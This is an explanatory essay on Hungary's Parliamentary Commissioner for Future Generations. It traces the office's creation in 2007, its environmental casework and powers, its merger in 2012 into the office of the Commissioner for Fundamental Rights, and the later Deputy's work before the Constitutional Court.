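# Hungary's Ombudsman for Future Generations as a model for long-term governance

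## How Hungary came to create an ombudsman for future generations

The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations was a Hungarian official, independent of the government, who protected the interests of people not yet born, mainly through environmental law. Parliament created the post in 2007 and filled it in May 2008. The post lasted until the end of 2011. Parliament then merged it into the office of a single general ombudsman, where a deputy still does the work.

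People not yet born cannot vote, complain to an authority or go to court, although decisions made now determine much about the world they will live in. Governments also tend to neglect effects that fall after the next election, and this short-termism weighs most heavily on people who will not be alive for several elections. *Speaking for the Voiceless* (Gosseries and Jàvor, 2008) compares the unborn with homeless people and undocumented migrants, for whom states also do too little but who at least exist and can speak. Future people will be able to speak too, but often only after the damage is irreversible or whoever caused it is dead. *The Hungarian Ombudsman for Future Generations*, which Bandi wrote while he held the deputy's post, quotes the conclusion of Hungary's national sustainability strategy that, since the unborn have no vote, the living can protect them only by restricting their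 own freedom, through morals, constitutions or institutions.

An ombudsman is a public official, independent of government, who investigates complaints against authorities and recommends remedies, which makes the office a fairly mild institutional restriction on government. Hungary passed its first ombudsman law in 1993, and parliament elected the first ombudsmen in 1995. The constitution of the time allowed for separate commissioners for particular rights, and by the early 2000s Hungary had three: one for civil rights in general, one for national and ethnic minorities, and one for data protection. The President of the Republic nominated each commissioner, and parliament elected them for six years by a two-thirds majority. The civil rights commissioner was also responsible for the right to a healthy environment.

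In *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact*, Tóth Ambrusné (2010) argues that a specialised ombudsman is justified either when nobody can say exactly whose right the authorities have violated, or when the victims know so much less than the violators that legal aid in court would not make up the difference. Tóth Ambrusné, a legal adviser in the Commissioner's office, thought that the new post, Hungary's fourth ombudsman, met both tests. The first clearly applies to people who are not yet born.

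### The legal groundwork

The constitution recognised everyone's right to a healthy environment but did not mention future generations. In decision 64/1991, however, the Constitutional Court held that the right to life and human dignity required the state to give institutional protection to the living conditions of future generations. In decision 28/1994, it held that the constitution also required the state to keep nature from deteriorating before those generations inherit it.

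*A jövő nemzedékek országgyűlési biztosának beszámolója 2008–2009* (Fülöp, 2010), the independent Commissioner's first report to parliament, sets out the Court's reasoning in the 1994 decision. Most fundamental rights are claims that a person can press against the state, but the Court held that the right to a healthy environment consists mostly of duties on the state. The state must meet these duties by passing laws and running institutions, and these guarantees have to make up for the lack of a personal claim. The decision says that the state has no "liberty of letting the condition of the environment deteriorate", as translated in the *Comprehensive Summary of the Report of the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations* (Office of the Parliamentary Commissioners of Hungary, 2010).

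This leads to the rule of non-retrogression, under which the state may not lower the existing level of environmental protection unless another right or constitutional principle requires it. For example, the government could not lift a marsh's protected status just to let a developer build holiday flats or to save the wardens' wages. It would have to show that another constitutional right or principle made the change necessary, and it could then reduce protection only as far as necessary.

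The non-retrogression rule is useful to anyone who represents future generations, because it eases a difficulty that Gosseries and Jàvor raise. An ombudsman for future generations cannot consult the people he represents, so he has to work out what they are entitled to expect from the living, which is a hard philosophical question. The rule answers a small part of it by treating today's level of protection as a minimum. A lawyer can check whether a new law falls below that minimum without any theory of justice between generations. The rule does not help where today's level is already too low.

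The two decisions required protective institutions but let parliament choose which ones. After 1994, parliament went thirteen years without creating an ombudsman of this kind.

### Védegylet's campaign

According to the Commissioner's office, the idea had already appeared in an early-1990s draft of what became the 1995 Act on environmental protection. Baranyai (2008), also on the office's staff, notes in the presentation *Novel institutions relating to sustainable development in Hungary* that the final Act left out the "green ombudsman" but kept a consultative National Council on the Environment.

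Védegylet ("Protect the Future"), an environmental group that young activists founded in Budapest in spring 2000, turned the idea into a campaign. Gosseries and Jàvor credit one of its founders, András Lányi, with proposing a spokesperson for future generations during a brainstorming session. László Sólyom, then a member of the group, wrote the law. He was an unusually prominent recruit, having been the first president of the Constitutional Court from 1990 to 1998, when it made both decisions.

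Published accounts disagree about when he wrote the draft. Krajnyák (2023), in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*, dates Védegylet's draft to 1990, which cannot be right because the group was founded ten years later. Fülöp's report gives 2001. Debisso and Szabó (2021), in *An Institution for a Sustainable Future*, give May 2000, which is the most convincing date. They also record that Védegylet set up a civil committee in November 2000 that followed the draft's procedural rules, so the draft must have existed by then. The text reached parliament in 2001, with the international lawyer Boldizsár Nagy as a second contributor. The 1990 date may come from the earlier discussion around the environment Act.

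Sólyom modelled the draft on the 1993 ombudsman law and argued that the new office most needed independence, broad powers and the freedom to act without waiting for a complaint. In an essay that Védegylet published in 2000, he compared the ombudsman to a legal guardian, because future generations, like children and some people with disabilities, cannot defend their own rights.

Two members of parliament, Katalin Szili and Gyula Hegyi, introduced the bill in 2001. Two committees discussed it, but one of the large parties withheld its support, and the bill seemed very far from the two-thirds majority it needed.

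In November 2000, before parliament had created the office, Védegylet and other Hungarian groups formed a committee called Representation of Future Generations, which acted as a "shadow" ombudsman. It took up cases in which someone had seriously infringed the right to a healthy environment, and it published a yearly volume on its finished and ongoing proceedings. Fülöp's report describes its work a little more modestly, as at least compiling the country's environmental complaints and problems. The committee had none of an ombudsman's legal powers, so it could not test whether the office would work, but it kept the subject under discussion until 2006 and gave the campaigners actual cases to point to. Védegylet also lobbied for a European ombudsman for future generations.

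In 2006 the group tried parliament again, expecting that few parties would want to oppose such a plainly well-meaning proposal in an election year. Two committees approved the bill this time, but the parliamentary term ended before the final vote.

### The five-party deal of 2007

After two failures, Védegylet concluded that it needed the support of all five parties in parliament. The fullest account of how it won that support is by Tóth Ambrusné, an employee of the office Védegylet had campaigned for. Her account relies on an interview with Benedek Jávor, a former member of Védegylet and co-author of the 2008 essay with Gosseries, so it is the campaigners' own version of events. Its outline agrees with other records.

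The governing Socialists were easy to persuade, since the two sponsors of the original bill came from their ranks. Fidesz, the largest opposition party, came round when the campaigners stressed the new ombudsman's strong powers to investigate state authorities, which appealed to a party out of government. The Alliance of Free Democrats was harder to win over because it wanted a cheap state and would not vote for an additional public body. The compromise was to create the new ombudsman but abolish the post of deputy to the civil rights commissioner, so that the number of ombudsmen would not grow. Fülöp's report describes the abolition as taking effect together with the new law, while Somody (2007), in *A „tisztességes ember érdeke”*, places parliament's decision to abolish the post around the middle of 2007, in anticipation of the new office. Tóth Ambrusné does not explain what persuaded the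 two smaller parties, the Christian Democrats and the Hungarian Democratic Forum.

Timing helped in two ways. Hungarian politics was very tense after a leaked speech in which the Prime Minister spoke of withholding budget information before the election, and all the parties stood to benefit from showing voters that they could still cooperate. Climate change was also in the news, as the Stern Report on its economics and the fourth assessment of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change both appeared at about this time. Sólyom had become President of the Republic in 2005. The presidency has little formal power, but Debisso and Szabó say his backing was indispensable because most parties like to stay on good terms with the President. Szabó later served as deputy for future generations.

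As a final tactic, Védegylet called a press conference straight after the parties' round-table meeting and announced the agreement. Once the agreement was public, it would have been too politically damaging for any party to withdraw or to reopen the argument about the most important powers.

A pressure group, a sympathetic President and a bargain between parties produced the new office, in circumstances that would be difficult to arrange on purpose. Baranyai wrote in 2008 that the office was not the result of deliberate government policy.

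### What the Act kept and what it dropped

The final text of the bill, the Hungarian Parliament's *Egységes javaslat* (2007), lists one sponsor from each of the five parties. Parliament passed it almost unanimously as Act CXLV of 2007, an amendment to the 1993 ombudsman law. Several accounts date the vote to December, but Sólyom (2007) gives the date as 26 November in a letter written on 4 December to the Speaker, Katalin Szili. Szili had co-sponsored the failed bill six years earlier.

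Tóth Ambrusné reports that 85 percent of the powers in Védegylet's proposal survived, but she does not say how they were counted, so the figure is best treated as an impression. It is also hard to reconcile with Fülöp's report that relatively little of the original concept remained in the law, hardly more than the words "future generations" in the title.

The two judgements are compatible because one concerns the ombudsman's powers and the other concerns the subjects on which he could use them. Parliament kept the proposed powers to demand documents, call on polluters to stop, comment on draft laws and go to court, but it narrowed the range of subjects. Védegylet, Sólyom and Nagy had imagined someone who would assess the country's whole course of development and speak up for future people wherever it threatened them. Baranyai lists social rights, children's rights and development plans among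 the matters they wanted to cover. Under the Act, parliament elects the Commissioner "to protect the fundamental right to a healthy environment", and candidates must have either outstanding theoretical knowledge of environmental or nature conservation law or at least ten years' practice in it. Baranyai concluded that Hungary had adopted an environmental ombudsman with no reference to future generations. That slightly overstates the case, since the Act lets the Commissioner comment on local plans that directly affect future generations' quality of life.

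The ombudsman's focus on the environment was probably due in part to the law. Hungary's constitution allowed for specialised commissioners to protect particular fundamental rights. It included a right to a healthy environment, which two Constitutional Court decisions had addressed, but no right of future generations. A wider remit, covering for example a duty not to leave excessive debts, would have had no comparable constitutional basis.

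Two months after the first Commissioner's election, Gosseries and Jàvor warned that his mandate might prove too narrow, because obligations between generations also concern pensions, public debt, health care and education. Jàvor gave this warning even though he is also the source for the cheerful account of the deal. The Commissioner's office tried to interpret the mandate more broadly. It argued that protecting the present generation's environment largely overlaps with protecting that of later generations, and that the name of the post itself implied a duty to represent them. This argument is reasonable for the environment, but it does not extend the mandate to matters such as pensions.

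### Three failed votes and an election

The Act gave the President thirty days to name a candidate. On 4 December 2007 Sólyom proposed Boldizsár Nagy, who had worked on the draft and had published a plea for future generations as early as 1994. The Hungarian Parliament's human rights committee backed him with all 16 votes, according to its *Állásfoglalása az állampolgári jogok országgyűlési biztosának megválasztásáról* (2007), but the full parliament rejected him and went on to reject two more nominations. The committee's *Állásfoglalása a jövő nemzedékek országgyűlési biztosának megválasztásáról* (2008) records weaker support for a later candidate, Ágnes Bogdányiné Mészáros, with 10 votes for, 2 against and 7 abstentions.

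The parties complained that Sólyom had not consulted them. He had instead consulted civil rights and environmental groups, explaining in his letter that he thought it important to hear them before nominating anyone. The lack of consultation cannot fully explain the failed votes, because by Fülöp's account Sólyom made all four nominations without separate talks with the parties, and the fourth succeeded. Parliament and Sólyom had also disagreed over nominations before the new office existed. The Parliamentary Commissioner for Civil Rights' annual report for 2007 records that in June of that year parliament refused his first choice for general ombudsman, László Majtényi. The failed votes are therefore poor evidence that members regretted the law they had just passed.

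The fourth nominee was Sándor Fülöp, whom the British group FDSD (2014) describes as an environmental lawyer, academic and former public prosecutor. Parliament elected him by the required two-thirds majority on 26 May 2008, six months after creating the post.

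## What the independent office could do and what it achieved

The law protected Fülöp well against pressure from the government. Parliament had elected him by a two-thirds vote on the President's nomination, and could remove him only by the same majority and for exceptional reasons. His six-year term was two years longer than parliament's. He reported to parliament every year but could continue his work whether or not it accepted the report. Parliament also set his budget, which Tóth Ambrusné gives as 266.8 million forints for 2009 and 259.2 million for 2010.

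The budget paid for a staff of about 35, including 19 lawyers, two economists, two biologists, an engineer, a climate expert and a doctor. Fülöp's second report to parliament, *Beszámoló a jövő nemzedékek országgyűlési biztosának 2010. évi tevékenységéről* (2011), describes this as the first Hungarian ombudsman's office to employ many experts who were not lawyers. Pay and payroll contributions made up about 92 percent of the office's spending in 2010, excluding overheads shared with the other ombudsmen.

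These guarantees protected the Commissioner more than his staff. Eleven staff members left in 2010, mostly because of the change of government, and several took senior posts in the new administration. They may have brought some of the office's thinking into the ministries. But these moves also meant that staff could be criticising the state shortly before seeking jobs from it.

### From complaint to statement

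Anyone could complain to the Commissioner, and he could also open an investigation on his own initiative. He usually took a complaint only after the complainant had exhausted the ordinary appeals to the authorities. He had to refuse it if the final official decision was more than a year old or if the case had already gone to court.

A team of lawyers and at least one scientist from the relevant field then drew up an investigation plan, in which they first had to establish that the case fell within the Commissioner's remit. The team could enter any premises and see any document without a court's permission. It visited the site, talked to residents and to the officials who had handled the case, and sent a draft statement to everyone concerned, including the authority under criticism. After considering their comments, the Commissioner issued a final statement setting out the facts, any "impropriety"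 (a breach of constitutional rights) and his proposed remedy. The recipients had to answer by a deadline, and the office's rules required staff to check later whether they had done what they promised.

In a 2010 interview, Fülöp told Johnson and Asquith that circulating drafts made the findings more credible. It also slowed the office down. In his second report, he acknowledged that many environmental professionals wanted a more outspoken and active Commissioner, but explained that the method seldom allowed an instant opinion.

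The red sludge disaster shows what the slower method could offer. In October 2010 a reservoir of toxic industrial waste burst in western Hungary, and Fülöp did not publish his two statements on it until 2011. Országgyűlés Fenntartható fejlődés bizottsága's *Jegyzőkönyv* (2012), the minutes of parliament's committee on sustainable development, records his summary of them. In the first, he found that five authorities had each assumed for about fifteen years that the reservoir was another's responsibility, so nobody had checked whether its dams were stable. In the second, he found a gap in waste law. The waste in the reservoir was classed as non-hazardous, and the hazardous liquid was treated as part of the production process rather than as waste, so officials could issue permits without including the liquid in the load on the dams.

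### Recommendations and legal powers

Most of the Commissioner's statements ended in recommendations, which were not binding. He had to persuade the recipients that he was right, and he often used the press to pressure them.

The Act also gave him some powers with legal effect. He could seek the suspension of an official decision, such as a building permit, if it looked unlawful and carrying it out might irreversibly damage the environment. He could call on any person or company to stop an activity that harmed the environment and, if the answer was unsatisfactory, ask a court to halt it. He could also appeal against environmental decisions, start lawsuits over them and join other people's lawsuits. Hungary's other three ombudsmen had weaker powers. The Act's official reasoning for the difference was that environmental damage is often irreversible, so a recommendation that arrives after the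 damage does little good.

Even so, the Commissioner could not cancel a permit himself. He could only get a case before someone who could, and argue it. The clearest example is a military radar station that the Ministry of Defence planned on a hill above Pécs, a city of 160,000 people, inside the protective zone of one of the city's drinking water sources. The city and an environmental group sued, and Fülöp's office supported them with four long written arguments. A Budapest court held that special military rules overrode the protection of the water, but the Supreme Court annulled the building permit. According to the Office of the Parliamentary Commissioners of Hungary, the minister then announced that the station would not go on that hill. Fülöp's second report claims that the office helped the people of Pécs to win, and notes that the judgment agreed with its arguments on several points.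 It is hard to tell how much the office helped, since the city and the group were already fighting the case.

He also joined a civil lawsuit against a metal works whose brown smoke and smell spread over a village in Borsod county. In 2010 an appeal court finally banned the activity.

### Bills, petitions and research

Ministries had to consult the Commissioner on every bill and government plan that affected the environment. He could comment on local councils' plans and address parliamentary committees. He could also speak in plenary sessions, a right that few people outside parliament have, though he had not used it by the time of his first report. He could ask the Constitutional Court to review any law he thought violated the right to a healthy environment. In principle, these were his most useful powers, because one good amendment can prevent many later complaints.

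In practice Fülöp depended on members of parliament to take up his points. When the government introduced a new forestry bill without sending it to him, he put his objections to the environmental committee, and several members tabled amendments identical to his comments. He failed to stop a bill that let the authorities exempt some users of thermal water from having to pump it back underground. The committee backed him unanimously and the President vetoed the law, but parliament passed it anyway. Fülöp told Johnson and Asquith that the committee supported him almost unanimously in practically every case, so its support was evidently a poor predictor of how the full parliament would vote.

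The office also did research on its own initiative. It calculated a "carbon budget", the total greenhouse gas that Hungary could emit between 2000 and 2049. Before the 2010 election, it asked the parties to commit to an 80 percent cut in emissions by 2050. It looked for measures of progress to supplement gross domestic product. It also supported villages trying to live sustainably, and learned that the successful ones usually depended on a few very determined people.

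### What the figures cover

By the end of 2009 the office had received 422 complaints, opened 271 investigations and completed 97 of them. Nearly two thirds were still open, which Tóth Ambrusné, then on the office's staff, attributes to the work of setting up a new institution. The office had issued 37 statements and found improprieties in 26 cases. It had also received 119 government initiatives, joined 81 consultations and proposed 17 new laws or amendments.

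The office estimated that the authorities accepted its view and changed their decisions in roughly half of individual cases, but it gave no count. If the estimate refers to the 26 cases with improprieties, that would be about 13 changed decisions.

Later figures are hard to compare with these. Fülöp's second report lists 382 cases in 2008, 694 in 2009 and 874 in 2010, but it includes consultations, conferences and other files. Only 36 percent of the 2010 cases, about 318, were complaints, so complaints may not have risen as steeply as the total. The report lists nearly 50 statements for 2010, and in May 2012 Fülöp told the parliamentary committee that the office had issued more than 200 in four years. He was then working alone on the full account of the last independent year, Alapvető Jogok Biztosának Hivatala's *Beszámoló a jövő nemzedékek országgyűlési biztosának 2011. évi tevékenységéről*.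 About twenty people had worked on the earlier reports.

All these numbers measure the office's work and the immediate response to it. Estimating the effect on future people would require knowing what would have happened without the office, whether the protection lasted, and whether the harm moved elsewhere, as when a developer who fails in one district builds in the next. Tóth Ambrusné accepts that long-term impact is very difficult to measure, so she tests the office against five preconditions for it: independence, suitable powers, active use of those powers, measures that could work in theory, and proper funding. She reasonably concludes that the office did well on these, but meeting them shows only that it could have had an effect.

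A case could also look quite different a year later. The council of Páty, near Budapest, had approved a golf course, a hotel and at least 1,400 homes, and it rejected the Commissioner's objections. Tóth Ambrusné lists this among the cases without direct impact. Fülöp then publicised the dispute and petitioned the Constitutional Court, and he claimed in his second report that his intervention had kept the plans from taking effect. The case of the Nagyberek wetland, by contrast, looked less successful with time. The owner had been drying out the wetland for more than ten years so that it could be used for big-game hunting, and after the case became public in 2011 the government promised firm action. Benedek Jávor, who had campaigned for the office and by 2012 chaired the committee, told Fülöp that as far as he knew the same firm still leased the land under the same water permit. He also asked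 how far the recommendations changed what legislators and authorities did.

According to Fülöp's second report, the office helped save several thousand hectares of green land. He told the committee that Hungary was losing 130 hectares a day. At that rate, the country would lose several thousand hectares in a matter of weeks.

### A building plan and a power plant

The council of Budapest's District XV wanted to change its local plan to allow denser building near a busy motorway. According to Tóth Ambrusné, noise and air pollution there already exceeded the legal limits. The office's own summary seems to describe the same site, a former estate of the national railway company, but puts noise and pollution close to the limits rather than above them. Either way, more flats and less greenery would have worsened both problems, and the Commissioner argued that the plan was incompatible with sustainable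 development and the rule of non-retrogression. The council did not pass the plan and ordered an environmental assessment.

This is fairly good evidence that the office changed a decision, since the council did what the statement called for. It is weaker evidence of a lasting benefit, because the council intended to review the plan after the assessment and could still have approved some version of it. The clearest beneficiaries were the current residents. Later residents would also gain if the land stayed green, because a built-up site rarely becomes a park again.

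The Szerencs case was much larger. A company planned a 50-megawatt straw-burning power plant close to the vineyards of Tokaj, a UNESCO World Heritage Site. Fülöp contrasted it with the usual plants of three or four megawatts, which serve a village or two. The Szerencs plant would have needed fuel from up to 80 kilometres away and 200 round trips by large trucks every day. Growing energy grass instead of burning straw would have changed the landscape for which Tokaj was listed. The investigation found that no authority had assessed the effects on the World Heritage Site before issuing the permits.

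The supervising authority rejected the Commissioner's recommendations. He sued and lost, and in 2010 the case was before the Supreme Court. By then the investor's financial backers seemed to have withdrawn, which Fülöp attributed to the long local conflict. The Szerencs investigation also contributed to a new law. It found that Hungary had not properly implemented the World Heritage Convention, and the culture ministry, which had failed to produce a World Heritage Act for more than twenty years, started work on one and involved the office in the drafting. The office thought its statement on demolitions in Budapest's old Jewish quarter had also speeded up the Act.

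It is less clear which side future generations would have taken in the Szerencs dispute. They have an interest in both the Tokaj landscape and electricity that doesn't come from fossil fuels. Fülöp called it "a tragic conflict" when an environmental investment causes environmental harm. His objections to the plant's size, traffic and efficiency were sensible, but they do not settle how much of the landscape future people would give up for cleaner power.

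### Obstacles

Ministries sometimes sent the Commissioner their bills too late for him to comment usefully, or not at all. His exclusion from European Union business was probably more damaging. The Act required him to help shape Hungary's position in EU institutions, but the government did not give him the relevant documents. By Tóth Ambrusné's estimate, 80 to 90 percent of Hungarian environmental law comes from the EU, so he had no say in most of it until the member states had settled its content.

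Some authorities also withheld files. Despite repeated requests, the minister in charge of the Prime Minister's Office refused to hand over papers about the money Hungary had earned by selling emission rights. An investigation into the Bátaapáti nuclear waste store took up to three years because the authorities and developers were reluctant to release information. Fülöp told the committee in 2012 that Bátaapáti was the only case of this kind, which seems to conflict with the minister's refusal.

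Where a lot of money was at stake, developers and councils usually disputed the Commissioner's right to investigate. One such dispute concerned a state holding company's plan to reorganise public waterworks. He replied that water is part of the natural heritage and that later generations' existence depends on protecting it. The company eventually gave up the plan. In 2010 the environment ministry accepted his suggestion of individual limits for smelly businesses, but he received no answer to his proposals on shipping on the Danube, the siting of schools and the regulation of air shows.

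The office's clearest failure was on the 2010 budget. The Commissioner wanted the state to phase out subsidies for heavily polluting activities, tax labour less and pay for energy-saving renovation, all without adding to the national debt. He issued a statement, wrote to the Prime Minister and held a conference, but by Tóth Ambrusné's account none of this affected the budget. She also names budget planning as one of the fields where the office felt most essential. The need may well have been greatest there, but his legal tools were weakest, because Hungary had no rules for budgets comparable to the noise rules a lawyer can check a building permit against. The 1995 environment Act provided for an environmental analysis that could have filled this gap, but fifteen years later the detailed rules for it still did not exist.

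### How Fülöp represented the unborn

In *Interview with new trustee Dr. Sándor Fülöp* (Lotherington, 2016), a conversation between two trustees of the same foundation, Fülöp called his approach "more pragmatic than philosophical". He believed that local communities know their own environmental problems best. He argued that a community that decides openly and together can filter out selfish and short-sighted economic interests and find solutions for all its members, including the young and the unborn. He also gave more weight to the near future, reasoning that people alive now share responsibility for the distant future with the generations in between.

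This approach suited an office that worked mainly from complaints, but it also focused the office on problems that living people notice. Noise was the most common subject in 2010, with about 17 percent of cases. Energy accounted for about 1 percent, although the office considered energy policy crucial for future generations. People complain about a loud café straight away, but rising emissions may not bother them for decades. On this evidence, Baranyai's description of the post as an environmental ombudsman fits the complaints work better than its official name does.

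Fülöp's trust in local communities is also hard to reconcile with what he told the committee about local politics. He said that councillors all support the environment in principle but find it hard to resist a quick vote that multiplies the value of their own or their relatives' land. He could answer that such councils evade their communities, and he did describe councils that sent out a harmless plan for comment and then changed it before the vote. But a whole village may prefer jobs now to clean groundwater later. Counting the unborn as members of the community does not help them in that case, because nobody at the meeting is responsible for objecting on their behalf.

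The argument for favouring the near future works only for damage that later generations can still repair. Fülöp gave the committee a good example of a permanent loss. A state gene bank had only two trees left of one fruit variety, and the variety was lost when floodwater killed one and lightning struck the other. His office had investigated the funding of gene banks on its own initiative, and it arranged for churches to plant old varieties in their gardens. More than 80 gardens signed up. The office also warned that the planned expansion of the Paks nuclear plant could block alternative energy sources for decades. Work of this kind fits the office's name much better, but investigations that the office opened itself made up only about 2 percent of its cases in 2010. That share understates the effort involved, since one such investigation could take far longer than a dispute over a noisy café.

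## The 2012 merger and the deputy's work since

In April 2010 Fidesz and its ally, the Christian Democrats, won 263 of the 386 seats in parliament, just over two thirds. Until then, no party or alliance could remove Fülöp or rewrite the ombudsman law alone, because both required a two-thirds majority. The new majority could do both, and could also replace the constitution, without opposition votes. In 2011 it adopted the Fundamental Law and Act CXI, which set up a new ombudsman system. Both took effect on 1 January 2012. Fülöp's post ceased to exist more than two years before his term was due to end, so nobody had to dismiss him.

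The Act merged the ombudsmen for civil rights, minorities and future generations into one office under a Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, with one deputy for minorities and another for future generations. A separate authority took over data protection. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending the data protection commissioner's term early. EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent, but not environmental ombudsmen, so the ruling did not help Fülöp.

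### Why parliament merged the offices

According to Krajnyák, the official reasoning for the relevant article of the Fundamental Law does not explain the change. Legal writers have explained it on the grounds that a growing number of ombudsmen would divide up the protection of rights, interpret the same rights differently and come into conflict.

The government does not seem to have singled out the green office. The minorities ombudsman lost his independence in the same way, and one reform eliminated all four separate posts. The Fundamental Law also includes far more about future generations than the old constitution did, although such wording is easier for a government to accept than an independent critic with 35 staff.

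Parliament also dropped the independent Commissioner's strongest powers, which were to call on polluters to stop and to sue them if they refused. The general reorganisation did not require this, since parliament could have given these powers to the new Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. Krajnyák notes that Fülöp had seldom used them, partly because they resembled the work of the environmental authorities and so blurred the line between the ombudsman and the government. That may be why parliament dropped them.

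Fülöp opposed the merger while the constitution was being drafted. He argued that environmental cases draw on many fields, including transport, planning and energy, and that an ombudsman inside a hierarchy could not analyse them properly. He also argued that abolishing the separate office would reduce existing institutional protection, in effect applying the non-retrogression rule to his own post. Before the office closed, he asked the Constitutional Court to review the reform. The case then passed to his legal successor, the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, who owed his post to that reform and did not pursue the case. The Court rejected the petition in June 2012 without ruling on the merits of Fülöp's arguments.

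Fülöp had more success with the wording of the constitution. He had asked for explicit references to future generations, and the final text contains several. It also provides for a deputy to protect their interests, but it omits the principles of precaution and prevention he had proposed. Fülöp stayed on as Deputy at first but resigned in 2012, and parliament elected Marcel Szabó, a law professor, to replace him.

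### Powers before and after

The following comparison draws on Krajnyák and on Debisso and Szabó.

| | Independent Commissioner, 2008–2011 | Deputy, since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | By the President of the Republic | By the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights |
| Investigations | Opened them himself | May propose them to the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights and take part |
| Constitutional Court | Could petition it himself | May ask the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights to petition it; may submit opinions |
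| Polluters | Could call on them to stop and sue them | No such power |
| Draft laws | Commented directly | Comments formally through the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights; may propose laws and speak in committees |
| Staff and budget | Own staff; parliament set the budget | A unit within the office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights |

Parliament still elects the Deputy by a two-thirds majority for six years, but the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights now nominates him and must consent to his most important steps. Fülöp took the Páty building plan to the Constitutional Court on his own authority, whereas a Deputy would first have to convince the Commissioner.

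If the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights refuses the Deputy's request to open an investigation or petition the Constitutional Court, the Act requires the Commissioner to report the refusal to parliament in his annual report and give reasons, but the refusal stands. Debisso and Szabó call this rule an important guarantee and write that, up to 2021, no Commissioner had refused an investigation. That may reflect good cooperation, but a Deputy can also avoid refusals by not making requests he expects to fail.

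Krajnyák also reports that the Deputy's position improved somewhat after 2012. A 2013 amendment extended the deputies' powers, and the office set up a secretariat for them and took on more staff.

### A wider mandate

On paper, the Deputy's mandate is much broader than Fülöp's was. Article 30(3) of the Fundamental Law makes him responsible for "the interests of future generations", not just for the right to a healthy environment. Article P declares natural resources, biodiversity and cultural treasures the "common heritage of the nation", which the state and everyone else must preserve for future generations. Another article caps government debt, so work on debt now has the constitutional basis it lacked in 2007.

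Szabó has made the fullest case that the new arrangement is an improvement. He was the Deputy from 2012 to 2016 and then became a constitutional judge. His co-author, Kinga Debisso, was an adviser at the Ministry of Justice when their article appeared. They argue that the Deputy acts independently within his own field, even though his unit belongs to a larger office, and that he can issue warnings before the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights is entitled to act. They also think that when governments are cutting bureaucracy, other countries are more likely to extend an existing ombudsman's office than to found a new one.

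Their main example of useful cooperation is a water dispute in Ózd. In the summer of 2013 the town closed several public standpipes because some poor families had not paid their debts. Szabó and the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights issued a joint report, arguing that everyone has a right to a minimum amount of drinking water, whatever their means. They added that water is an environmental resource that should be protected for later generations. The case shows how a combined office can address poverty and the environment together. It is a weaker example of representing the unborn, since the people without water were alive and the general ombudsman could have defended them without a Deputy.

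The same article also complicates the defence of the wider mandate. Debisso and Szabó say that education, health care and state debt all fall within the Deputy's field, but that the Deputy will be able to act on such a broad reading only once the institution is better established. They conclude that bodies of this kind should concentrate on conserving nature and natural resources, and almost all the work they describe is environmental. The office's holders have thus largely kept to environmental matters, even though the Fundamental Law removed that legal limit.

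The critics have the stronger case on independence. Szabó is right that a legal mandate can matter more than organisational structure, but the mandate's powers also shrank. Fülöp could act even if every other official in the ombudsman system objected, while the Deputy can oppose them only by speaking, writing and persuading.

### The work of Szabó and Bándi

Szabó used early warnings in a dispute over a mobile dam that Budapest was planning in 2013 on a northern stretch of the Danube. The dam would have meant felling much of the riverside forest, and he used press releases and public events to argue that other methods could prevent floods without removing the trees. In 2015 he called on the government to protect one of the last habitats of a mole-rat with about 400 individuals left in the wild, and the national park directorate proposed nationally protected status for the largest Hungarian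 site. He also proposed planting a native tree for every newborn child. Parliament did not adopt the plan, but in 2020 the government announced it would plant ten trees for every baby. Debisso and Szabó do not show that his proposal led to this.

In April 2014 the deputy also brought together institutions for future generations from several countries at a conference in the Hungarian parliament. Representatives of 44 institutions signed a memorandum in support of such bodies, and the participants agreed to form the Network of Institutions for Future Generations to exchange methods and experience. This work raised the Hungarian office's international profile just after it had lost much of its domestic power.

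In February 2017, Parliament elected Gyula Bándi, an environmental lawyer, to succeed Szabó. Daily News Hungary's *Environmental lawyer Bandi elected as green ombudsman* gives the vote as 178 to 5. Bándi won a second six-year term on 7 December 2022 with 163 votes in favour, according to *Dr. Gyula Bándi re-elected as Deputy-Commissioner for Future Generations*, a notice from the office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights.

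Bándi's efforts to influence legislation had mixed results. In 2019 he presented a plan to make polluters pay more reliably for the damage they cause, through financial guarantees, a state fund for urgent clean-ups and land register entries for contaminated property. Several ministries had contributed, but parliament had not passed such a law when Krajnyák wrote in 2023. In 2020 he criticised a bill that would have treated irrigation wells differently from other uses of groundwater. The final law was better than the first draft, but it left some of his concerns for the government to settle.

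The Deputy and the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights published 13 joint reports in 2020, on subjects such as noise, waste and air quality. Fülöp's office issued nearly 50 statements in 2010. The comparison is rough because the Deputy also publishes his own statements, but the gap is consistent with a smaller role in individual cases.

### The Deputy in the Constitutional Court

The clearest achievements since 2012 are in constitutional law, and most of them came in cases that someone else had started. In decision 16/2015, the Constitutional Court struck down parts of an Act, passed but not yet in force, that would have let other state bodies take over the management of protected land from the national park directorates. Szabó had argued in a December 2014 statement that the directorates were best placed to preserve biodiversity because nature protection was their main task. By his own account,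 the statement influenced the decision, and the Court referred to it.

The Court also held that changing the institutions that protect nature can by itself lower the level of protection. Fülöp had made much the same argument about his own office five years earlier, but the Court had never examined it.

Members of parliament brought the case that led to decision 28/2017, which concerned the sale of state land in Natura 2000 areas, the EU's network of protected natural sites. For the first time, the Court invited the Deputy to submit an opinion. He and the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights submitted one jointly, and the Court relied on it in finding that the law lacked the guarantees needed to preserve the sites after a sale.

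Decision 13/2018 arose from a petition by the President of the Republic, who objected to an Act that would have let people drill wells and use groundwater without proper control. The President and the Court both quoted Bándi's arguments. Many other organisations, including the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, also opposed the Act. The Court struck down the rules and made the precautionary principle a constitutional requirement. Fülöp had failed to get this principle into the text of the Fundamental Law in 2011.

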